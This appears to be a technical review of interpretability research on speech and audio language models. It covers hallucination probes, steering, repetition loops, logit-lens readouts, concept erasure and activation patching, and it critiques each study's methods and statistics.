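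The preprint describes 150 good and 200 bad transcripts as a set of 400, with 70 percent for training, but they add up to 350. Nearly all the published accuracies for individual layers fit a set of 300, with 210 for training and 90 for testing, rather than 350 or 400. With 90 test items, an accuracy of 93 percent has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. From layer 10 upwards, the reported accuracies all lie between 88 and 93 percent, a difference of five transcripts, so the peak at layer 22 may be due to chance.

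The task is also easier than detecting hallucinations. It leaves out transcripts of middling quality, and a high error rate can come from ordinary mishearings. When Barański and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on their human-marked clips, its F1 score was only 53.1 percent. It found 49 percent of the hallucinations, and 58 percent of its warnings were right. Its accuracy was 87.1 percent, but a detector that never gave a warning would have been right about 85 percent of the time, because the reported scores imply that only about 15 percent of the test transcripts contained a hallucination.

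Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, probed all 32 decoder layers on the same data. Their best simple probes, at layers 14 to 16, ranked a hallucinated transcript above one without hallucinations in 81 to 82 percent of pairs. The other middle layers did nearly as well, while the lowest and highest layers did worse. A small recurrent network that received the states for every token raised the F1 score to 62.1 percent, compared with 23.6 percent for a classifier trained on Whisper's warning signs, such as the no-speech probability and how repetitive the text is. The middle decoder states therefore contain a good deal of evidence about hallucinations that Whisper's built-in checks miss. Most of the cases that every detector missed were single short words such as "was" or "the".

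The state of Whisper's decoder also seems to encode whether a clip contains speech. Glazer and colleagues trained probes on 400 speech clips and 400 clips of noise, music and other sounds, focusing on sounds that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. The probes were right every time from layer 10 to layer 28. But they used the state after the last token, so they may have detected differences in the written text rather than the sound, since the stock phrases Whisper writes for non-speech look different from audiobook sentences. A probe on the state before the first written word would avoid this problem.

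### Changing the states to prevent hallucinations

Aparin and colleagues tried to prevent hallucinations by changing what the encoder passes on. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a hidden state h as a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the state from the list:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The function σ leaves 50 entries of z active and sets the rest to zero. In Whisper-small, h has 768 numbers and z has 6,144. Because z has many entries and few are active at once, each may represent a single recognisable property, which a researcher can then strengthen or weaken.

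The researchers trained a classifier to predict from z whether a clip without speech would count as a hallucination, and picked the 25 entries with the largest weights. They then changed the list before rebuilding the state:

z′ = z + α · s · z̄

Here z̄ is each entry's average value, and s is −1 for entries that predict a hallucination, +1 for entries that predict its absence and 0 for all others. With α = 3, an entry that predicts hallucinations and averages 0.2 goes down by 0.6. For Whisper-large-v3, they changed only 10 entries per layer, but in two layers.

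| | Clips counted as hallucinations | Word errors, English audiobooks | Character errors, Chinese sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 72.63% | 3.50% | 21.96% |
| Whisper-small, layer 12 steered | 14.11% | 4.45% | 79.01% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 86.88% | 2.11% | 9.29% |
| Whisper-large-v3, layers 26 and 32 steered | 27.33% | 3.70% | 59.92% |

The method works fairly well for English but ruins the transcription of Chinese. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder's training data, which contained no Chinese speech. Even without steering, passing the states through the autoencoder raised the Chinese error rate. A lower hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean better transcripts, because the rate depends on Whisper's two confidence signals and not on the text. Steering could lower it by making the model less confident while the decoder still wrote the same sentence.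 Steering the first layer of Whisper-small lowered the rate to 0.89 percent but raised the English word error rate to 124 percent.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala intervene in the decoder. They compare its states for non-speech clips that trigger text with its states for clips that Whisper correctly leaves blank, and find the few directions in which the two groups differ most. If the rows of a matrix B hold these directions, the corrected state is

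h̃ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

With α = 1, this removes everything the state contains along those directions. In Whisper-large-v3, removing four directions from layer 28 cut the hallucination rate on a test set of environmental sounds from 44.25 to 1.50 percent. The removal raised the no-speech probability, so Whisper's filter discarded the text. On a validation set, however, the filter then also rejected 9.69 percent of real speech recordings. Applying the correction only where the no-speech probability was already at least 5 percent reduced those rejections to 1.85 percent and left a hallucination rate of 8.38 percent on the environmental sounds.

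Changes at the end of the encoder and changes late in the decoder both reduce hallucinations, so the success of either doesn't show where the problem begins. A model can also hallucinate less because it has learned to write less, whatever the sound. Zolkepli found this in a version of Whisper that developers had trained further on Malay speech and non-speech audio. It wrote words for only 16.7 percent of silent clips, but it also wrote nothing for 58.0 percent of clips in which a speaker really repeated something. Zolkepli then trained large-v3 on non-speech audio together with synthetic voices speaking the stock phrases. In the best version, the share of silent clips for which the model wrote words fell from 61.9 to 2.4 percent, while the share of spoken phrases it recovered rose from 69.8 to 82.7 percent. But the character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5 to 39.8 percent.

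In *Listen like a Teacher*, Tripathi, Menon and colleagues (2026) use *adaptive layer attention* to give the decoder information from multiple encoder layers instead of only the last. They group layers with similar states and train an attention module to combine the groups. They then train the model on noisy recordings to match the internal states of a teacher model that receives the clean versions. They report notably fewer hallucinations and word errors in noise, without losing performance on clean speech.

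This fits the idea that lower layers keep useful information in a format the original decoder can't use, since here a trained module translates it. But training on noisy recordings could help without any access to lower layers. The fairest comparison is with an ordinary Whisper-small trained on the same recordings. *Listen Like a Teacher* (2025), the preprint of the same work, includes that model among its baselines. If adding only the attention module, without the teacher, improved on this baseline, that would show that the extra layers help.

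### Do loops from a shortened encoder have the same cause?

Loops from a shortened encoder and loops in normal use both come from a decoder that reuses its own text, and both can repeat words that the speaker said. Cross-attention is the only decoder component that stopped loops in normal use when patched, and it is also the only route by which a shortened encoder can affect the decoder.

Loops in ordinary transcription and loops from the shortened encoder also occur under similar conditions. Glazer and colleagues observed loops in ordinary transcription when speech was fragmented, very noisy or unclear, and when speakers switched languages. Blanking out parts of a recording also causes them, but recordings without any speech seldom do. With the shortened encoder, the low layers typically produce no transcript, while the layers just below the top, where some of the words are already readable,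 typically produce loops. In both cases, loops seem to occur when there is enough evidence to start a transcript but too little to move it forward.

Unclear evidence can't be the whole explanation, though. Glazer and colleagues also found that a speaker who says "hey" ten times can trigger hundreds of repetitions, even though each "hey" may be clear. The model presumably has trouble keeping count.

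Changing the decoder alone can also cause loops. Zolkepli tested Whisper-large-v3 and its faster variant, turbo, which has 4 decoder layers instead of 32, on clips that repeat a sound a known number of times. At the 95th percentile, large-v3 wrote the correct number of repetitions and turbo wrote 18.3 times too many. Turbo's encoder is complete, so its loops don't come from missing encoder layers. Which clips cause loops also depends on the model. Turbo looped on only 17.2 percent of the clips that Zolkepli had collected because large-v3 looped on them.

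Similar output can also have different origins inside a model. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) compared two kinds of repetition in a model that takes images and text. Signs of repetition appeared in layers 0 to 3 when attackers had designed the input to cause runaway repetition, and between layers 9 and 18 when the input was benign. The benign cases weren't spontaneous failures, so the parallel with speech is loose.

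On this evidence, the two kinds of loop probably have different triggers. With a shortened encoder, the decoder receives states in an unfamiliar format for every recording, which would explain why loops are so common. In normal use the format is familiar, so something unusual about the recording has to set off the loop. In either case, once the decoder has written the same phrase a few times, its own text may keep the loop going.

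Nobody has tested this on the same recordings. Glazer and colleagues shortened the encoder for audiobooks and Mandarin speech but patched the decoder for clips from Common Voice. A researcher could match each of the 102 loop-prone recordings with an ordinary one of the same language and length, then decode both from every encoder layer above 25. If the loop-prone recordings produced loops at more of these layers, the readout would reflect something relevant to the normal failure. If both groups produced loops equally often, the readout would help little in predicting that failure.

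The researcher could then try to stop the loops from the shortened encoder by changing cross-attention in layer 23 and head 13 in layer 18. They could set the component's output to zero or copy in states from a shortened run that didn't loop. Copying states from a normal run wouldn't be a fair test, because it would also give the decoder information from a finished encoder. If changing head 13 stopped both kinds of loop and changing most other heads stopped neither, the decoder would be getting stuck in the same way, even if the triggers were different.

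## Does the model use what can be read from its layers?

A word can be readable in a model's layers without affecting its output. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* describes Qwen3-Omni processing a recording of a rolling skateboard, for which the correct answer was "Skateboard". At one audio position, the logit lens returned the Chinese word for skiing for several layers and then stopped returning it. Qwen3-Omni may have used the idea of skiing to reach an answer, or the word may be a by-product of how the model represents skateboards, and the logit lens can't show which.

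A hidden state affects the output only if a later step uses it. If "nine" becomes readable at an audio position only after the answer positions have last drawn information from that position, it has no effect on the answer. After the last layer, the model no longer uses the audio positions, because it computes the next token from the state at the final position alone. The logit lens tends to find the most words in the top layers, where they have the least opportunity to affect the output.

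### Giving the readable text to a second model

Billa began by comparing answers. If a transcript contains everything a task requires, an audio language model should answer like a *cascade*, in which Whisper writes a transcript and a text model answers from it. To make the comparison fair, Billa gave the cascade the same language model that Ultravox contains, Llama-3.1-8B. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

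κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On news stories with four possible topics, Ultravox and its cascade reached 0.93. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time. But two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. Billa therefore also built an *implicit cascade*, in which the logit lens turned Ultravox's layer-31 states at the audio positions into text and a second copy of Llama answered from that text.

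| Task | κ, implicit cascade and Ultravox | κ, Whisper cascade and Ultravox | Accuracy, implicit cascade | Accuracy, Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.943 | 0.933 | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Sentiment | 0.141 | 0.737 | 51.3% | 84.2% |
| Commonsense questions | 0.253 | 0.800 | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| Emotion | 0.154 | 0.556 | 22.4% | 42.1% |

The news result is striking because only about a third of the tokens in the lens's text occur in the real transcript, but a few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a topic. High accuracy accounts for part of the agreement, because two systems this accurate would reach a κ of about 0.69 even if their errors were unrelated. The rest comes from shared errors, which two copies of the same language model are likely to make.

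The implicit cascade performed at about chance on sentiment. Billa suggests that the lens's text loses negations and intensifiers. Ultravox got 84 percent right, so it must have used information that this text doesn't contain.

Billa treats close agreement as a sign that the text at the audio positions causes the prediction. Layer 31 is a poor place to test this because Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers. Depending on where the numbering starts, later positions can attend to the layer-31 audio states in one more layer or in none. The news result shows that the readable text is enough to identify the topic, but Ultravox may not use that text.

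### Erasing the words

*Concept erasure* removes from hidden states the directions that allow a linear reader to predict a chosen property. If the model needs the property, its answers should get worse. Billa used a method from *LEACE* (2023), which proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when the average state is the same for every class. The method makes the averages equal while changing the states as little as possible:

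r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all states. W rescales the state so that every direction varies equally, P keeps only the part correlated with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For example, suppose each state has two uncorrelated coordinates, and the words "nine" and "five" are equally common. If the states for "nine" average (3, 1) and those for "five" average (1, 1), the method sets the first coordinate of every state to 2 and leaves the second unchanged.

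Billa applied erasers at nine layers of each model at once. Each table cell gives percent accuracy for Ultravox and then Qwen2-Audio, and the last row gives the accuracy of random guessing among the permitted answers.

| What Billa erased | Directions | News topic | Sentiment | Commonsense | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 82.9 / 80.6 | 86.1 / 83.0 | 70.4 / 63.6 | 40.8 / 43.5 |
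| First word of the transcript ("text") | 159 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Characters in order | 49 | 9.0 / 0.0 | 63.8 / 0.0 | 44.9 / 0.0 | 3.1 / 0.0 |
| Character frequencies | 48 | 5.9 / 20.1 | 19.4 / 35.5 | 19.6 / 6.5 | 3.1 / 4.1 |
| Pitch and loudness | 2 | 70.0 / 75.1 | 70.4 / 79.1 | 50.8 / 57.1 | 37.7 / 25.5 |
| Random directions | 159 | 78.9 / 74.0 | 84.6 / 79.5 | 58.6 / 51.0 | 18.9 / 19.1 |
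| *Guessing* | – | 25 | 50 | 20 | 14 |

An accuracy of zero is too low to support Billa's conclusion that both models need their internal text. A model that could no longer use the audio but could still write would pick one of the permitted labels, and on sentiment it would be right about half the time. To score zero with valid labels, it would have to pick the wrong one every time, which would require information about the right one. It is much more likely that the models stopped producing valid answers.

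This is plausible because the erasers ran on every forward pass, including those that generated the answer. A language model probably uses many of the same directions to represent words in the audio, words in the question and words it is about to generate, so removing those directions could disrupt all three.

Billa also switched off the centring step that uses μ, because μ came from audio positions and using it on generated text made the model collapse. The collapse also shows that an eraser can stop a model from writing properly. In the small example, switching off centring sets the first number to 0 instead of 2, which moves every state away from its usual range. The *LEACE* paper compares its method with an older one that lacks the centring term and also ignores correlations between directions. Erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of the text model LLaMA-7B raised prediction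 error from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with the older method. Guessing from word frequencies alone gives an error of 2.90.

The label for the most destructive condition, "text", is also misleading, because Billa fitted that eraser only to the first word of each recording. Recognising that a story is about football doesn't require knowing whether it began with "the", so the eraser must have removed much more than information about the first word.

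Erasing random directions did far less damage, which Billa takes as confirmation that the collapse is specific to text. This control matches the number of directions erased but not how much of the state's variation they contain. If that variation were spread evenly, 159 random directions out of about 4,096 would contain around 4 percent of it, while the directions that distinguish words may contain far more.

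Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, show that a collapse in accuracy after erasure can mislead. They used an older erasure method to remove grammatical relations from BERT, and its accuracy at predicting words fell from 94 to 9 percent. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 5 percent, so the collapse was not evidence that BERT needed the grammar. With LEACE, accuracy was 87 percent after removing grammatical relations and 94 percent after removing random directions. They also recommend putting the erased labels back to see whether performance recovers, which Billa's experiment does not do.

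Simpler checks could also help show whether erasure harms the model's processing of audio or its ability to write an answer. A researcher could erase only at the audio positions and compare the probabilities of the permitted labels, so that the model never has to write. The researcher could also give the model a written transcript with the erasers still on. If accuracy again falls to zero, the damage is not specific to audio.

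Replacing information may work better than removing it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested both on BERT, using sentences whose verb must agree with a singular or plural subject. Methods that made a singular subject look plural worked as intended far more reliably than two methods that erased the distinction, neither of which was LEACE. Replacement also lets researchers predict a specific answer. If they change "nine" to "five" in the hidden states and the model then answers "five", general damage is an unlikely explanation.

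Billa uses the pitch-and-loudness row as evidence that the models largely fail to use the acoustic information they keep. Erasing the two directions lowered Ultravox's emotion score by only 3 points, which fits the claim, at least for the pitch and loudness information a linear reader can extract. Qwen2-Audio's score fell by 18 points, and Billa suggests that the model partly uses the sound. But random erasure lowered its score by 24 points, and Billa also warns that emotion scores are sensitive to any disturbance. On sentiment, where the words should be enough, Ultravox's score fell by 16 points. Those recordings used synthetic voices, so the erasure may have removed something specific to them.

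### Copying states from one run to another

Activation patching, the method that stopped most of Whisper's loops, tests whether a model uses the information in a state by copying that state into another run rather than deleting it. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with a text model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one state from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run shifts the answer towards "Paris", that state was sufficient to cause the change in that context. If the answer doesn't shift, the relevant information was elsewhere, or the model had a second copy.

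Copying states from one run into another is less informative the more states are copied. Replacing the states at every position of a layer makes the rest of the run repeat the one they came from, whatever those states contain.

### The Nixon clip

*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* combines patching with the logit lens. Its best-known example is a clip with the question of which president was forced to resign. Asked to transcribe the clip, Qwen3-Omni wrote a few garbled characters, and its description of the clip mentioned only a president, a senator and other political figures. But at neighbouring audio positions, the lens ranked "water" and "gate" first out of about 152,000 tokens, and it also gave "scandal", "president" and "Nixon". "Nixon" was one of the printed options, but the audio positions can't attend to the options.

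The researchers interpret this as a chain of inference from the event to the person, but they acknowledge as a limitation that the speaker may simply have said "Watergate". The lens would then show "water" followed by "gate" at neighbouring positions as the model processed the word, much as the interleaved models gave "king" partway through "kingdom". If the model had inferred the idea instead, there would be no obvious reason for its parts to appear in the order they are pronounced. A failed transcription doesn't prove that the word wasn't spoken, but listening to the clip could settle the matter.

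The researchers also checked ten unrelated words, such as "banana" and "umbrella", which almost never appeared. Other words about American politics would have been a harder test. If "Reagan" and "election" ranked nearly as high as "Nixon" and "scandal", the lens would have shown little more than the general subject.

Other readings are clearly more than transcripts. On English inputs, 38.5 percent of the top-ranked words were Chinese. The Chinese word for music ranked first somewhere in 30 percent of music clips, compared with 6 percent of other clips, so the output matrix's bias toward common Chinese tokens can't fully explain why Chinese words appear. These words probably reflect meanings that the model represents similarly across languages.

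### Readable at the top, used further down

The researchers checked that the readings depend on the sound by keeping the question and options identical and replacing the recording with silence or with a different clip of the same category. They used 140 clips with four options each and scored how often the lens ranked the correct option highest. For the patching test, they chose ten clips for which the model answered correctly with the audio and wrongly when they set the spectrogram to zero. They copied the audio-position states from the normal run into the run without sound, one band of layers at a time.

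| Layers | Lens, real recording | Lens, different clip | Lens, silence | Answers restored by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 41.0% | 31.8% | 38.0% | 10 of 10 |
| 17–38 | 40.0% | 32.2% | 21.8% | 9 of 10 |
| Above 38 | 48.9% | 26.3% | 34.7% | 0 of 10 |

In the middle band, the real recording scores 18 points higher than silence. This comparison favors the real recording because the score takes the best rank over all audio positions, and silence has fewer of them. A different clip is a fairer comparison because it has a similar number of positions. The real recording scores higher than the different clip by 8 points in the middle band (p = 0.015) and by 23 points in the layers above.

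The last row shows that an answer can be easy to read from the layers even where the model makes little use of it. Above layer 38, the lens reads the correct answer from the audio positions more often than anywhere else, yet copying those states restored the answer in none of ten cases. By that depth, the information needed had apparently already reached the later positions. With only ten cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 30 percent, but copying also closed only 4.8 percent of the average gap between the two runs' scores, compared with 89.1 percent in the middle band. If Ultravox works in the same way, the text that Billa read at layer 31 came too late to influence its answers.

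The ten successes in the lowest band are less informative. Copying the audio states near the input restores nearly all the information from the recording, so the right answer should return. The middle band has a similar problem, because the copied states contained the readable words along with everything else about the recording, so the result doesn't show that the model used the words. Copying the middle-band states at the text positions instead also restored nine of ten answers, because those positions had already attended to the audio. The researchers say the test localises only coarsely.

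They also deleted single layers by passing each layer's input straight to the next. Over 40 clips, deleting layer 0 lowered accuracy by 65 points, while deleting any layer between the first and last lowered it by at most 10 points, or four clips. They conclude that layer 0 takes in the sound and that the recall of answers is spread over many layers. But deleting layer 0 also affects how the model processes the question. Running the same deletion on written questions without audio would show how much of the drop is specific to audio. The middle layers may still contribute despite the small effects of deleting them, since the residual stream preserves everything earlier layers added and a neighbouring layer may do similar work.

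### Wrong concepts at 12 percent of the depth

The same study traces where wrong answers begin. It uses 73 clips that Qwen3-Omni answered correctly from the audio but wrongly from its own written description. For one roaring sound, the model answered "Lion" from the recording and "Wolf" from the description. In the runs that used descriptions, the wrong concept first became dominant at a median of 12 percent of the model's depth, around layer 6. The researchers conclude that hallucinations usually start early and that the model never revises them.

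These runs contained no audio. The model answered from a text that left out the decisive detail, and "wolf" is a sensible guess from a description of an animal noise. The result therefore doesn't show where errors arise when the model listens to audio.

Layer 6 is also well below layer 17, where the band on which the researchers base their main claims begins. They call readings from early layers noisy by construction. Noise alone can make an onset look early. If a layer ranked four options at random, the option that the model eventually chose would come first one time in four. Over six independent layers, it would come first at least once with a probability of

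1 − 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.82

Neighbouring layers aren't independent, and a definition requiring the wrong option to stay ahead would be much harder to satisfy by chance. Measuring the onset of correct answers in the same way would be a useful control. When the model hears the real recording, the lens begins to favour correct answers at about the same depth, so 12 percent depth may be where the lens starts to return anything meaningful.

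### The position where the answer begins

Other researchers have patched the last position before the answer. In *Beyond Text Following*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five audio language models recordings with false written descriptions. In one example, an alarm sounds continuously for 23 seconds, but the text says the sound is not constant. The models gave the answer supported by the audio in 76.6 percent of cases when they received the audio alone, but in only 18.0 percent when the false description was added.

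Gao and colleagues then took the cases where the model was right without the description but wrong with it, and copied states from the right run into the wrong one. Copying the state at the last position before the answer restored the right answer in 81 percent of cases on average. Copying the states at the audio positions never did, and they take this as a sign that perception isn't the problem.

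The zero follows from the layout of the prompt. The audio comes before the description and attention runs only backwards, so the description can't affect the audio states. They are identical in both runs, and copying them from one run to the other changes nothing. The 81 percent partly reflects copying the answer itself, because in the upper layers the state at the last position already contains much of what the model is about to say. The experiment therefore shows roughly when the two runs diverge in a way that decides the output, but not where the model stores what it heard.

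If editing a state changes a model's answer, that doesn't prove the unedited model uses that state. Peng and Nuchged calculated the average difference between the states for two tones of voice, such as angry and neutral, and added it at the answer position. The probabilities shifted in the expected direction in all 18 combinations of model and task. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry clips that the model recognised rose from 37 to 100 percent. But a strong enough edit also made models give the same answer for some clips from the other class. The method also worked on DeSTA2.5-Audio, which normally calls every question a statement. In that model, the edit made the state affect the answer in a way that ordinary runs showed no sign of.

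### When a diagnosis makes transcription worse

*Mechanistic Insights into Audio-Language Models for Impaired Speech* applies patching to a transcription problem. Dysarthria is a speech impairment caused by poor control of the muscles used for speaking. Gemma-4-E2B, a small Gemma 4 model with an audio encoder, can transcribe dysarthric speech less accurately when the prompt includes clinical information about the speaker than when it receives only the audio.

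The researchers ran the model with both prompts. At a middle decoder layer, they replaced the state of the final input token in the clinical run with the corresponding state from the audio-only run. This closed 57 to 60 percent of the gap in word error rate. The swap also worked in the other direction. More than half of the harm therefore passes through a single position just before the transcript begins, and much of it probably concerns how the model approaches the task. The rest may come from other positions, because each new word of the transcript can still attend to the clinical text.

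The study also found that about 27 of the state's numbers were enough to identify the prompt with 99.8 percent accuracy, but patching only these closed 1 to 10 percent of the gap. Patching the other 1,516 closed 40 to 59 percent. Someone using a probe to locate the prompt's influence would therefore have picked the 27 numbers and missed most of the effect. However, these are less than 2 percent of the state, so each may still contribute at least as much as the average number among the rest. Patching 27 randomly chosen numbers would provide the missing comparison.

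A learned linear correction of the state, which needs only one run, also closed 60 percent of the gap. On difficult recordings it did slightly better than the audio-only prompt.

### Direct and indirect routes to the answer

*Attention knockout* stops information from passing between positions instead of changing what they contain. To block information from position j to position i, a researcher sets the attention score between them to minus infinity, which makes the weight wᵢⱼ zero. In *Direct or Mediated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in four audio language models, including Qwen3-Omni, for five neighbouring layers at a time. They blocked one of three routes: from the audio to the written prompt, from the prompt to the answer, or from the audio directly to the answer.

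Blocking the direct route generally damaged transcription the most. On multiple-choice questions about sounds, blocking either of the routes through the prompt generally did more damage than blocking the direct one. The researchers conclude that a model transcribes by drawing on the audio directly as it writes, but answers questions from information already collected at the prompt positions. This fits the patching result for Qwen3-Omni, where the text positions in the middle layers contained enough information to restore nine of ten answers.

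Part of the contrast may come from how the researchers divided the sequence. They define answer positions as the tokens the model has generated. But a language model chooses its first answer token at the last position of the prompt, before any answer position exists. If that token settles a multiple-choice question, blocking the direct route cannot change the choice. In a transcript, the model chooses nearly all the tokens at answer positions, where the block can affect them. Repeating the test with the last prompt position counted as part of the answer would show how much of the contrast remains.

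Zhang and colleagues found that joining two clips raised word error rates by at most 1.3 percentage points, but the models did much worse on questions about which sounds occurred, in what order and where. MiMo-Audio recognised 95 percent of single spoken commands but correctly answered only 41 percent of the questions about pairs. A linear probe on its prompt positions still identified the commands in the pairs with 84 percent accuracy. As in the pitch test, the probe's task was easier than the model's, because the probe didn't have to compare the two halves itself.

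The knockout results don't directly explain this failure. The researchers blocked attention on ordinary recordings that the models handled well, because the effect of blocking is hard to interpret when the answer is already wrong. They also note that removing some attention weights increases the others, so blocking attention can disturb the model in ways unrelated to the missing information.

### How precisely each test locates a cause

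| Test | What it can locate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit cascade | A layer whose readable text is sufficient for a task | Whether the model reads that text |
| Concept erasure | A type of information the output needs, if the controls hold | Which of the erased layers matters, and whether listening or writing failed |
| Waveform swap | Layers where the readout depends on the sound | Whether those layers affect the answer |
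| Patching audio positions | The depth after which the answer no longer depends on them | Which part of their contents mattered |
| Patching the last input position | The depth at which a difference between two runs has reached it | Where the difference arose |
| Deleting one layer | Layers that no other layer can replace | Work that several layers share |
| Attention knockout | Groups of positions that exchange something the output needs | What they exchange, and whether other routes exist |

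None of these experiments changed only a single readable word. A researcher could record "the ferry leaves at nine" and "the ferry leaves at five" in the same voice and ask the model for the departure time. At a middle layer where the lens returns "nine" for the first recording, the researcher would take the component of the audio states that raises the lens's score for "nine" over "five" and replace only that component with its value from the second recording. If the model then answered "five", and equally large changes in random directions had no effect, the model would be using the word in the form the lens reads. If the answer changed only after the researcher copied in the whole states for that word from the second recording, the model would be relying on something about the word that the lens does not detect.
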